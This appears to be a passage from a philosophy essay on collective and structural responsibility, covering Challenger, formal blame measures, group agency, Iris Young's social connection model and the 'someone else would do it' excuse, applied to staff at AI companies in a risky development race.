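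The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She initially suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had largely followed the rules.

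Vaughan traces the problem to 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any erosion. The engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint had enough margin, and treated the erosion as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and each time the engineers and managers widened the range of what they accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 they expected slightly burnt O-rings, and under NASA's culture, anyone who wanted to reopen the question needed hard numbers. Boisjoly couldn't supply them and could say only that the cold took the joint "away from goodness".

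This structural explanation supports premise 1 of the systemic argument, that the harm would have happened whoever held the positions, because other managers who had spent five years in the same culture would probably have seen the risk in much the same way. Critics think the explanation excuses the managers. The philosopher Robert Allinson argues in *Saving Human Lives* (2005) that such accounts make individual responsibility disappear, even though identifiable people overrode an explicit warning. In his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), McDonald also holds particular managers responsible.

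The critics have a good case about the night before the launch. Boisjoly and his colleagues had worked in the same culture and seen the same erosion, and they still opposed launching. Some managers objected too. McDonald, who worked for the same company under pressure from the same customer, refused to sign, and Lund himself had opposed the launch an hour earlier. This weakens the reply that engineers and managers differed because of their positions, which would make the difference structural. Vaughan explains very well why the managers found the risk tolerable, but a different person in Lund's position might have stopped the launch.

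By Thompson's conditions, the four managers helped cause the launch, since Hardy had said he would respect a recommendation against it. They had a customer to please, but nobody compelled them. Ignorance is their best excuse. The commission later compared all the earlier flights, including the undamaged ones, and found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers could have made that comparison that night, but nobody did. The managers' ignorance reduces their blame somewhat but doesn't remove it, because they knew that the people who understood the joint best thought it might fail.

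A purely structural history can also give future officials poor guidance. Thompson makes this criticism of the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that naming culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds the decision understandable but argues that officials learn less from an account that leaves out what individuals did wrong.

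### Measuring a share of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose scoring the responsibility of each person who helped cause an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, nobody else has to switch, so each supporter scores 1. In a 1,001–0 win, each supporter scores 1/501.

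The score shrinks as the majority grows, but it never reaches zero for anyone who was a cause. It therefore fits the weaker version of premise 2, that each person is less to blame when the harm didn't depend on her, but not the stronger version, that she isn't to blame at all.

Under the formula, each Thiokol manager's score depends on the voting rule, and nobody seems to have set one for the four of them. If any one of them could have blocked the recommendation to launch, each scores 1. If three votes were enough to pass it, one other manager would have had to switch before anyone's vote was decisive, so each scores 1/2.

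Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the responsibility a person should expect to have given what she believes beforehand. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use the beliefs a person ought to have had. A doctor who never checked whether a drug was dangerous for his patient has a low degree of blame given his actual beliefs and a high one given the beliefs he should have had.

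Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude people's intentions and available alternatives from the measure, and accept that moral judgment needs both. The measure also counts only the smallest group through which a person was responsible. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), players 1 and 3 are responsible as a pair, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs and the others to only one. Likewise, a manager whose help every plan requires could score no higher than either of two subordinates who can replace each other.

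Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add probabilities and costs. Let δ be the amount by which a person's action raises the probability of the harm compared with some alternative, and let *c* be the extra cost to her of the alternative, or zero if there is none. Her blameworthiness relative to that alternative is δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *N* is larger than any of the costs. A larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse. Her overall blameworthiness is the highest score against any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, δ is 1, but the cost is so great that Bob may deserve almost no blame.

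This formula works poorly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who overfish a lake. Each one makes almost no difference, so each gets a score close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group separately, and assign it more blame the easier it would have been for its members to coordinate. By that standard, a company's staff could be considerably to blame as a group for a dangerous product if they could easily have organised against it, even though each employee's own score is tiny.

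The two formulas also give opposite results when someone else would have caused the same harm. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy, who was standing by, would have broken it if she hadn't. Chockler and Halpern's method lets us hold fixed that Billy didn't throw. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy, so *k* is 0 and she scores 1. In the newer formula, δ is 0 because the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does, so her blameworthiness is also 0. An engineer's excuse that a rival would have built the same model works only if the newer formula is right about blame. Neither formula can settle whether replaceability matters, because each starts from a different assumption about it.

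### When a company decides what its managers oppose

All these scores are assigned to individual people. Some philosophers think the company itself can deserve blame, and they rely heavily on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers will release a product only if the tests were adequate and the results were clean. They judge as follows.

| Manager | Were the tests adequate? | Were the results clean? | Release? |
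|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority isn't. Two out of three think the tests were adequate, and two out of three think the results were clean. By the managers' own rule they should release the product, yet two out of three oppose releasing it. If the company follows the votes on the two questions, it releases a product against the wishes of most of its managers. If it follows the vote on release, it can't give a consistent reason for its decision.

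Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of votes. In *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that an organisation can therefore stay consistent only if its official view sometimes differs from what most of its members think. An organisation with procedures for staying consistent in this way is a group agent, since it can form its own judgements and act on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a related distinction that Peter French drew in the 1980s between a crowd at a car accident, which is just a collection of people, and a corporation or university, whose decision procedures and identity survive changes in its membership.

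Pettit thinks that a group agent can be to blame even when none of its members is fully to blame. His *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Nearly two hundred people drowned. The man whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no indicator to show the captain that they were open. The official inquiry found that the company was infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness", but the courts couldn't identify any individual whose fault seemed serious enough for a fitting penalty.

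According to *Responsibility Incorporated*, companies routinely meet three conditions for being held responsible. They face significant choices, they can recognise that some options are better than others, and they can choose accordingly. A company's members may have excuses that the company itself lacks. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit gives a shorter argument that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, which roughly means that people can reason with them and hold them to their word.

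The three managers are a better example of this if the company adds a third condition, that the instructions warn users about known faults. Suppose each manager thinks a different condition fails. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a product that all three managers oppose. If the product kills someone, each manager can say she answered every question honestly and was against the release. Pettit would say that the company is still to blame.

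### Can nobody be responsible?

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is a competent agent, her conduct helped cause it, and she could reasonably have done something less likely to contribute to it. They don't think the discursive dilemma creates a void, because any of the managers could have voted differently. If Ben had joined Carla in answering no on the tests, the majority would have judged them inadequate and the company wouldn't have released the product. Ana and Carla could each also have prevented the release by changing an answer, and so could each of the three managers when there are three conditions. So every manager in Pettit's example scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

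Pettit's void depends on assuming that managers must not vote against what they believe. That is reasonable for safety assessments, because a company can't learn much from people who adjust their findings to get the result they want. But managers usually have other honest options. Ben could say that he thinks the results are bad and the release is dangerous, and ask for a direct vote on it. If he notices that the votes are about to lead to a release nobody supports and says nothing, he deserves some of the blame. Pettit's argument works best where people answer narrow questions without knowing how their answers will be combined, as may happen in a very large organisation.

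Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never leaves a void, and everyone who bears any responsibility always bears it for the same features of the outcome, then one person must be able to dictate the result. A group without a dictator must therefore accept either some voids or some fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, because voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the *Herald* sinking or the gas leak at Bhopal. Fragmentation also seems to describe *Challenger* quite well, since Lund was responsible for changing the recommendation and Mulloy for keeping the dispute from his superiors.

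A stricter test of responsibility produces more voids. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold a person responsible only if at some point she could have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever anyone else did. When everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure avoids voids on this test if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. In one of their examples, a university dean can make an unpopular decision himself or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is responsible. The dean is responsible whatever happens, because he could have made the decision himself.

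Applied to companies, the test implies that a chief executive who could refuse to release a model doesn't get rid of her responsibility by handing the decision to a committee. The test is less convincing about the committee itself. If all three members vote for something terrible, it would be odd to say that none of them is responsible just because the other two could have outvoted any member who objected. Braham and van Hees's test gives a better answer, because each member could at least have made the result less likely.

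The order in which people decide can also affect who is responsible. In an example involving fish and three factories, *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) finds that having the factories act simultaneously is probably the worst procedure for holding any one of them responsible. If they act in turn, the last factory is sometimes the only one responsible, though some sequences of choices still leave no factory individually responsible. At Thiokol, Lund knew what the other managers wanted before he gave way, so he could see what his agreement would do more clearly than he could have in a secret ballot.

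### The individualist reply

Other philosophers deny that companies can be to blame. Manuel Velasquez argued in a 1983 paper that a person is responsible for an act when it comes from her own intention and bodily movements. A company acts only through the movements of its employees, who control their own bodies. On this view, blaming the company for their acts is like blaming one person for what another freely does. Velasquez also worried that blaming companies would let guilty employees escape blame. Pettit's supporters can reply that employees carry out decisions they didn't make and may have opposed, so the intention behind an act can lie in the company's procedures even though employees perform it.

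Kirk Ludwig (2019) takes the individualist view further in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*. He holds that any blame a group deserves must go to its members, with none left over for the group itself. Any blame left over, he argues, would give nobody a reason to change. He also denies that each member's blame shrinks as the group grows. Suppose ten men beat someone to death with equal blows, all of which were needed to kill him. Ludwig thinks each man is as much to blame as if he had killed the victim alone, because each intended the death. If each were to blame for only a tenth of the death, a gang could reduce its members' blame to almost nothing by recruiting enough people.

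Ludwig says the same when nine men's blows would have been enough to kill. No single man then made the difference, but each still set out to do something that would kill. Ludwig compares them with a gunman who shoots his victim with two pistols at once. Nobody would excuse the gunman on the grounds that one bullet would have been enough.

Employees of an AI company don't intend a catastrophe, so their position is closer to that of ten men who are filling an aquarium tank with buckets of water and will get a bonus if they finish by noon. The men notice that a toddler has fallen in. They don't want him to drown, but they carry on until he does. Ludwig holds each man fully to blame, and says the same of men who work separately for a dollar a bucket, so long as they can see what their buckets will do together. He makes an exception for harms that are the sum of separate harms. If twenty bystanders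 each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each is to blame for only $1,000. Human extinction isn't a sum of that kind, so on Ludwig's view an engineer who foresees it as a result of her company's work might be as much to blame as if she had built the AI alone.

The tank example doesn't support such a harsh conclusion. Any of the ten men could have lifted the child out or shouted for someone to stop, and much of their guilt seems to come from failing to do so. Suppose one of them had shouted, but the others ignored him and he couldn't reach the child. If he then went back to carrying buckets for the bonus, he would still be acting badly, but it is much less clear that he would be as guilty as a lone murderer. The engineer is more like that man. Ludwig also sets aside hierarchy, authority and the division of tasks, which account for many of the differences between an engineer and a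 chief executive. His argument does show that a large workforce isn't enough to make each employee's blame negligible. The question of complicity is whether joining in a group's wrong can make someone guilty even if her own part changes nothing.

### Does blaming the company excuse its staff?

Several philosophers deny that blame is a fixed quantity, so that blaming a company would leave less for its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Zimmerman's example of a group pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Adding more people to the group doesn't reduce the blame each person deserves. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, likewise says that one official can be more responsible than another without their faults matching shares of a total, as they might if a court were dividing up compensation. So the ferry company could deserve blame for its sloppy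 routines without reducing the blame deserved by the man who slept through the departure.

Blaming the company sometimes reveals an excuse for an employee. If the company gave the captain no way of knowing that the doors were open, he is less to blame for sailing. But his excuse is that he didn't know, and he would have it even if no company could deserve blame. An executive who had turned down a request for warning lights would have no such excuse, and blaming the company wouldn't give him one.

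The dispute over group agents may matter less in practice than it seems. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that treating corporations as morally responsible achieves nothing useful that people couldn't achieve without it. Thompson points out that governments can fine an organisation, and the public can condemn it, whether or not it is a moral agent. Either way, individual people pay the fine and have to make any changes.

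The dispute does matter to the systemic argument, whose conclusion is that no one is to blame. If Pettit is right, a company may be to blame even when every employee has an excuse, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If Ludwig is right, companies can't be to blame, but premise 2 is false, since people can be fully to blame for a harm that would have happened without them. Defenders of the systemic view therefore have to reject both positions. They might say that companies aren't agents and that employees are to blame only for what depended on them, but then nobody would be to blame for some disasters that people could easily have prevented together.

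Thompson's own remedy is to decide in advance who will answer for the way an organisation works. A company or government would give particular people the job of watching for faults in its structure and the authority to correct them or recommend changes. If those people ignored a fault they should have found, everyone would know whom to blame, however many others had contributed to the disaster. Thompson thinks these overseers need to be independent and well informed, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. An AI company would face the same difficulty in choosing who should judge whether a model is safe to release. Its staff know the model best but may depend on the company for their salaries. Outsiders can be more independent, but they know only what the company lets them see.

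## Responsibility for changing a harmful system

Even if the systemic argument succeeds and nobody deserves blame for a dangerous race to build AI, somebody still has to deal with the danger. In the years before her death in 2006, the political theorist Iris Marion Young asked who must act when a harm comes from thousands of people going about their ordinary business. She accepted much of the systemic view but drew demanding conclusions from it.

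### A harm without a culprit

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. The few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, but she has spent her savings on a down payment for a car. She can't pay the deposit and may end up homeless.

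Nobody in Young's story has treated Sandy badly, and one letting agent went out of his way to help her. The developer, the landlords and the professionals who want to live in the city centre all act within the law and follow their own interests. Young still thinks Sandy's situation is more than bad luck, unlike being struck by lightning, because a housing market like this one will predictably leave some people without a decent home.

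In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) defines structural injustice as a situation in which people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same actions let other people dominate, or give them access to abundant resources.

Her other main example, the clothing industry, is closer to the AI race. Western retailers order through chains of importers, exporters and subcontractors, and the American retailer J.C. Penney dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner whose staff work sixteen-hour days can say that competitors keep trying to undercut him and that he is nearly insolvent. The exporters who press him for cheap clothes are under pressure from the big brands, and governments of poor countries fear losing investment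 if they regulate. Young thinks there is some truth in these claims. She says that for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else, which is much like the engineer's belief that a rival would build whatever her company didn't.

### Does a danger to everyone count?

Sandy loses while other people gain, but human extinction would kill the chief executives of AI companies along with everyone else, so it might seem to be a disaster without injustice. Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). He defines a structural harm as a merely unfortunate outcome of social processes. For a structural injustice, he requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust.

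If the danger is real, the AI race meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is harder to establish. In Scott Alexander's example of a polluted lake, each fish farm does to the others only what they do to it, so the pollution is a harm but hardly an injustice. The AI race is more like a lake that also supplies a town's drinking water. A fairly small number of people decide how much risk to take and receive the salaries and shares, while billions of others bear the risk without a say in it. This is unjust even if a disaster would also harm the people who chose the risk.

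Defenders of the companies can reply that outsiders will also gain, for example from new medicines. This partly answers the complaint about who benefits, but it doesn't give outsiders any control over the risk.

### Liability and social connection

Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the liability model, which she takes from legal reasoning, one looks for the people whose actions caused a harm and asks whether they acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. This works well for a robbery but badly for Sandy's case, because nobody can trace each part of her trouble to a particular person's decision.

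According to Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young also thinks a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without her action. This is close to premise 2 of the systemic argument, that nobody is to blame for a harm that would have happened whoever held the positions. Barry and Ferracioli object that courts and legal theorists widely reject this test. For example, if Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it, both women are liable.

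Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. She lists five differences from liability:

- Finding one person guilty doesn't clear the others. The thugs who beat factory workers are guilty of crimes, but the brands that sell the clothes still have a responsibility for the workers' conditions.
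- Normal practice is open to question. A court treats a crime as a departure from an acceptable background, whereas Young thinks that the background itself, such as how much brands spend on advertising compared with safe factories, may be unjust.
- The emphasis is on the future, because the harm is still going on.
- The responsibility is shared. Each person bears some of it personally, but nobody can measure the shares.
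- People can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't change how factories treat their workers.

Young doesn't mean the second model to replace the first. She says owners who break labour law should face punishment, and states that let them get away with it deserve blame. If a manager at an AI company hid the results of a failed safety test, Young could blame him in the ordinary way. His colleagues would still share a responsibility to change whatever had made hiding them attractive.

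Young thinks blame is a poor way to recruit people, because people who feel accused look for somebody else to accuse, or for an excuse, and in a structural injustice they easily find both. Barry and Ferracioli doubt that blame is a poor strategy. Campaigners against sweatshops blamed Nike by name, and ordinary shoppers responded by joining the campaign.

### How much each person should do

Most people take part in more unjust structures than they could ever work to change. Young offers four considerations for deciding what to do. Zheng (2018) summarises them in *What is My Role in Changing the System?* as power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

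Power is influence over the process that causes the harm. People who can't respond to every injustice should concentrate on those they can affect most. In the housing market, officials and the heads of large property firms have far more power than tenants. Young notes that powerful people often prefer things as they are, so people with less power have to press them to act.

Privilege means benefiting from the structure, with or without power over it. An affluent tenant can't change the housing market, but she could adapt to a fairer one without serious hardship, so Young asks more of her than of somebody who is barely coping. The responsibility that comes from having an interest in change falls most heavily on the victims, who have the most to gain and often understand best what is wrong. People have collective ability when they already belong to an organisation, such as a union, that they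 could use to address the problem.

Young counts victims among those responsible for changing the system, and critics complain that this comes close to blaming them for their own mistreatment. She replies that she isn't blaming anybody, and that outsiders who act without the victims' knowledge can make matters worse.

### When failing to act becomes blameworthy

In her foreword to Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees with Young about blame. According to Gunnemyr's *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Nussbaum argues that a person who puts off a forward-looking responsibility for too long may come to deserve blame.

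Barry and Ferracioli make a similar point. Suppose executives and consumers ignore the sweatshops for twenty years while millions of workers suffer. If Young doesn't hold those years against them, they owe no more than if they had helped all along, and nobody has much incentive to start helping. If she does, she returns to something like liability.

Gunnemyr thinks Young could accept Nussbaum's point without giving up much. A new chief executive's position makes her responsible for dealing with losses she did nothing to cause, and she deserves blame if she neglects that responsibility. This seems right, and it limits how far the systemic argument can excuse an engineer at an AI company. Even if she bears no blame for the AI race, she can become blameworthy by doing nothing about it year after year.

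Young says that people who take no action deserve criticism, though she doesn't explain very clearly how criticism differs from blame. Zheng's *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* offers a way to distinguish the two. Summative criticism is a final verdict on how someone did, like an exam mark, while formative criticism aims only to help her do better. A colleague could tell the engineer that she ought to have questioned a rushed release, and suggest how to do it next time, without condemning her. That is a sensible response to a first lapse, but after ten years of the same behaviour, it is hard to see why her colleagues should still withhold a verdict.

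Maeve McKeown, a political theorist and co-editor of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, thinks Young is too easy on powerful people. In her chapter, McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure if nobody intended it or could have foreseen it, and nobody can remedy it. It is avoidable if it was foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it but don't. It is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit from it.

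McKeown puts Sandy's case in the avoidable category. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's research on evictions in the United States, which found that about 90% of landlords in housing courts have lawyers and about 90% of tenants don't. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal help between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Governments therefore know of remedies and mostly choose not to pay for them. She considers sweatshops deliberate, because clothing multinationals lobby and set weak standards to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any purely structural injustice exists. Climate change might qualify, because stopping it may take a different economic system, but states and companies could still do much more than they do.

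McKeown holds that powerful agents bear moral responsibility for avoidable and deliberate injustice, and may be blameworthy. Their circumstances constrain them, but they have more room to choose than other people do.

Much of the danger from AI looks avoidable in her sense. Leaders of the main companies foresee it and have publicly estimated how likely it is, and they can test more thoroughly or delay a release. Only governments could reliably stop the whole race, so they also bear a large part of the responsibility. The word "deliberate" fits less well, because a clothing brand profits from low wages themselves, whereas an AI company profits from moving fast, not from the increased chance of killing everyone that results. But a company that lobbied against safety rules to keep its lead would be harder to distinguish from the clothing brands.

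*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* applies Young's social connection model to the Iraq war. It credits her with directing Americans towards dismantling the institutions that make unjust wars likely, but objects that her model leads people to play down the guilt of an electorate that voted to continue the war by re-electing George W. Bush. A group can be to blame for a choice and also responsible for changing the system in which it made that choice.

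### Is taking part what matters?

Young bases responsibility on taking part in the unjust process. Gunnemyr argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for this responsibility.

His main case against necessity concerns brothels in Thailand that hold teenage girls in debt bondage. If people with no connection to the trade could greatly reduce it with little sacrifice, surely they should. People who campaign against the trade in rhino horn don't usually buy any either, and they don't seem mistaken to think they have a responsibility to protest. McKeown has suggested that everyone takes part in the global economy, and so in everything that happens within it. Gunnemyr replies with an imaginary community of scientists, cut off from that economy, who invent something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories. They too ought to share it if doing so takes little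 sacrifice.

He also finds a tension in Young's model. Power, privilege and collective ability all concern what a person is able to do, and he thinks even a victim's interest matters because of the knowledge that comes with it. It would be strange for ability to matter so much in deciding what people should do but not in deciding who should do it.

Gunnemyr argues against sufficiency by pointing to the girls themselves, who take part in the trade but may be locked in and risk serious injury if they resist. Young can reply that people have discretion over how they meet their responsibilities, and Gunnemyr adds that they might also have discretion over when. For example, a parent must make sure his child learns to swim, but can choose how and when. This reply doesn't cover people who never get a reasonable chance to act, and Gunnemyr would excuse them. Others have a chance but also have stronger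 duties, like a factory worker whose children would go hungry if she joined a union. He says that she has a real obligation to resist, but that her duty to her family outweighs it.

Gunnemyr suspects that taking part in an injustice seems important only because it usually goes along with other things that are important. People who take part often helped cause the injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, have ties to the victims or can do something about it.

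The difference matters when someone resigns. If an AI researcher were responsible only because she took part, her responsibility might end on the day she left. On Gunnemyr's account, she would keep most of it, because she would still have her expertise and would already have benefited from her salary.

### Acting through a role

Another complaint is that Young tells people to organise without explaining how organising changes a structure, or how much of their lives they owe to that work. Zheng finds that Young relies mainly on putting pressure on powerful agents, who face constraints of their own.

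Zheng's answer begins with social roles, such as teacher, parent or employee. A role is a set of expectations that people have of anyone in a certain position and enforce with rewards and penalties, from grateful phone calls to suspension. These expectations never settle every detail, so each person has to form a view of what a good teacher or parent does. Zheng calls this view a role-ideal. By acting on it, people can push at the boundaries of their roles and change what others expect. For example, if a university dean privately favours a reform that other administrators are blocking, an open letter from professors and protests by students give the dean more room to act.

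This gives people a place to start. Nobody expects a teacher to process the untested rape kits in hospitals, but she can ask what is missing from her school's courses. It also keeps the burden manageable, because she already has to decide how to do her job well.

Young holds people responsible because they contribute causally to the structure, while Zheng holds them responsible because the structure consists of people performing their roles. This difference matters for the systemic argument because, on Zheng's view, people can't escape responsibility by showing that their own part makes no difference to the result. The engineer might ask why her role matters if the structure would be the same without her. Zheng would answer that the engineer is already expected to do her job well, which includes asking whether her work adds to an injustice.

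The weakness of this approach is that role-ideals conflict. One engineer may think a good engineer refuses to rush, while another may think a good engineer helps a careful company stay ahead of careless ones. Zheng accepts that the theory doesn't determine which ideal is right and says that people must settle this through argument. The theory therefore gives AI staff no guidance on the question that divides them most.

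Some roles may also be unjust in themselves. Zheng says that a good slave-owner would work towards a world without slave-owners, but most people would say that he should simply free his slaves. Anyone who believes that no company should be building frontier AI could similarly say that the engineer should quit.

People who benefit from a structure may also be slow to question their roles in it. Hayward makes this point about racial injustice in *Responsibility and ignorance*. She criticises Young for relying on privileged people to rethink their responsibilities when they have motives for staying ignorant, and argues that disruptive politics can interrupt that ignorance. AI staff who openly discuss extinction know about the danger, but they may still avoid thinking about what they are obliged to do about it.

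### An executive, a researcher and a cook

Three people at the same AI company show how unequally Young's four considerations spread the burden.

An executive has the most power. He can delay a model, pay for more testing, and ask governments for rules that would also bind his rivals. He is rich enough to bear the cost of a slower race, and his contacts with other executives and officials give him considerable collective ability. His interests are divided, since he wants to survive but his fortune may depend on winning. By Young's reasoning he has a great deal of responsibility, and other people shouldn't count on him to act on it unprompted.

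A senior researcher can't slow the company down alone. But she is well paid and could find other work, so she can take some risk with her career. She also has knowledge that most endangered people lack. In a sweatshop, the victims know which exits the owner has blocked. Almost everybody is a potential victim of AI, but few people outside the companies know how an unreleased model behaved in testing. Young asks victims to speak up because they are endangered and well informed. Both reasons apply to the researcher, and she doesn't have the excuse of poverty that victims often have.

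Her collective ability may matter most. McKeown borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who observes that a teacher has power over a student only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. An executive's power likewise depends on investors, suppliers and researchers going along with his plans. The company would struggle to replace a whole department, so she should find out how many of her colleagues share her worries and help them make demands together, as some AI staff have already done.

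The cook takes part too, since the researchers eat his lunches, but he has no say over the models and no special knowledge of them. If his pay is ordinary, losing the job could hurt his family badly, and his duty to them would outweigh a duty to protest. He might raise the matter in his union if he has one. Otherwise he owes roughly what any citizen does, such as voting with the danger in mind. His case supports Gunnemyr, because taking part seems to add very little to his responsibility once we account for what he gains and what he can do.

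So although Young blames few people for a structural injustice, she expects a lot from well-placed insiders. If the researcher says someone else would do her job, Young can agree, because that is why people have to act together. Neither resigning quietly nor staying and saying nothing would then do much to change the race. On this account, a researcher who believes the race would continue without her has more to do than one who could end it by leaving.

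## "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Young could agree that someone else would do the researcher's job and still expect a lot of her. Under premise 2 of the systemic argument, by contrast, the researcher isn't to blame for a harm that would have happened whoever held her position. Whether the harm would have happened anyway depends on her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work, with the same effects, if she declined it.

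### A job making weapons

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Most people wouldn't take the same excuse seriously from a hired killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only consequences make acts right or wrong.

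Glover uses an argument from David Lyons to reject a natural reply to the scientist, "What if everyone did that?" The scientist is suggesting that a qualified scientist may take a weapons job when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, not that all scientists should make weapons. Once the question about everyone includes that condition, it tends to get the same answer as the question about him alone.

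Glover thinks it is more useful to look at the side effects of taking the job. If the scientist declines, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. His refusal may have a small good influence on his colleagues, and he can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, years of pretence may make him less honest in the rest of his life. But a little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do less harm overall by accepting.

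Bernard Williams wanted a reason to refuse that didn't depend on weighing consequences. In one of his cases, a chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, a chemist who opposes such weapons. If George declines, someone far more zealous will take the job and do much more to further production. Williams argued that George still has a strong reason to decline, because the work goes against his deepest moral commitments.

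In the other case, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captured Indians. They offer to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, make the choice look too easy.

Glover has less sympathy with refusing, because other people suffer if Jim won't kill. He suspects that people admire the refusal because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. A man who can't bring himself to kill has a fine character, even if his decision is wrong.

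George and Jim could both make things better by accepting, but an engineer who says only that her replacement would do the same work can't claim to make things better by doing it herself.

### Doing good in a harmful job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues that a harmful job can be the best choice for someone who wants to help others. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity or earn three times as much elsewhere and give two thirds of it away. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her taking the charity job would save only one more life a week. Her donations would make much more difference, because whoever took the well-paid job instead would probably give little away. MacAskill concludes that it is often better to give from a large salary in a morally controversial industry,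 such as petrochemicals, than from a smaller salary in an innocent one.

He considers two objections, that such jobs harm people and that they violate the worker's integrity, and gives two conditions under which each fails.

The objection about harm fails if nobody ends up worse off than they would have been if someone else had taken the job. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer. The company emits no more carbon dioxide than it would with someone else in her place, and her donations help some of the world's poorest people. If those people understood the situation, they would all want her to take the job. MacAskill compares her to Jim, who kills a man the soldiers would have killed anyway.

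The objection can also fail if the harm is a side effect that the worker foresees but doesn't intend. A trader who speculates on wheat may make prices less stable and so hurt poor people. She probably hurts different people from those her replacement would have hurt, so some people are worse off because of her. MacAskill likens a trader who does less harm in total than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, the good she does with her pay has to be much greater than the harm. He compares this case to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die.

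The integrity objection fails if the worker has no deep commitment against the job. Many graduates don't object to finance or oil, and some are still working out what they believe. It also fails if her commitment is mistaken. Suppose a climate campaigner hates oil companies only because of the damage they do. If she could reduce that damage by working for one and donating her pay, her deeper commitment to reducing it counts in favour of the job.

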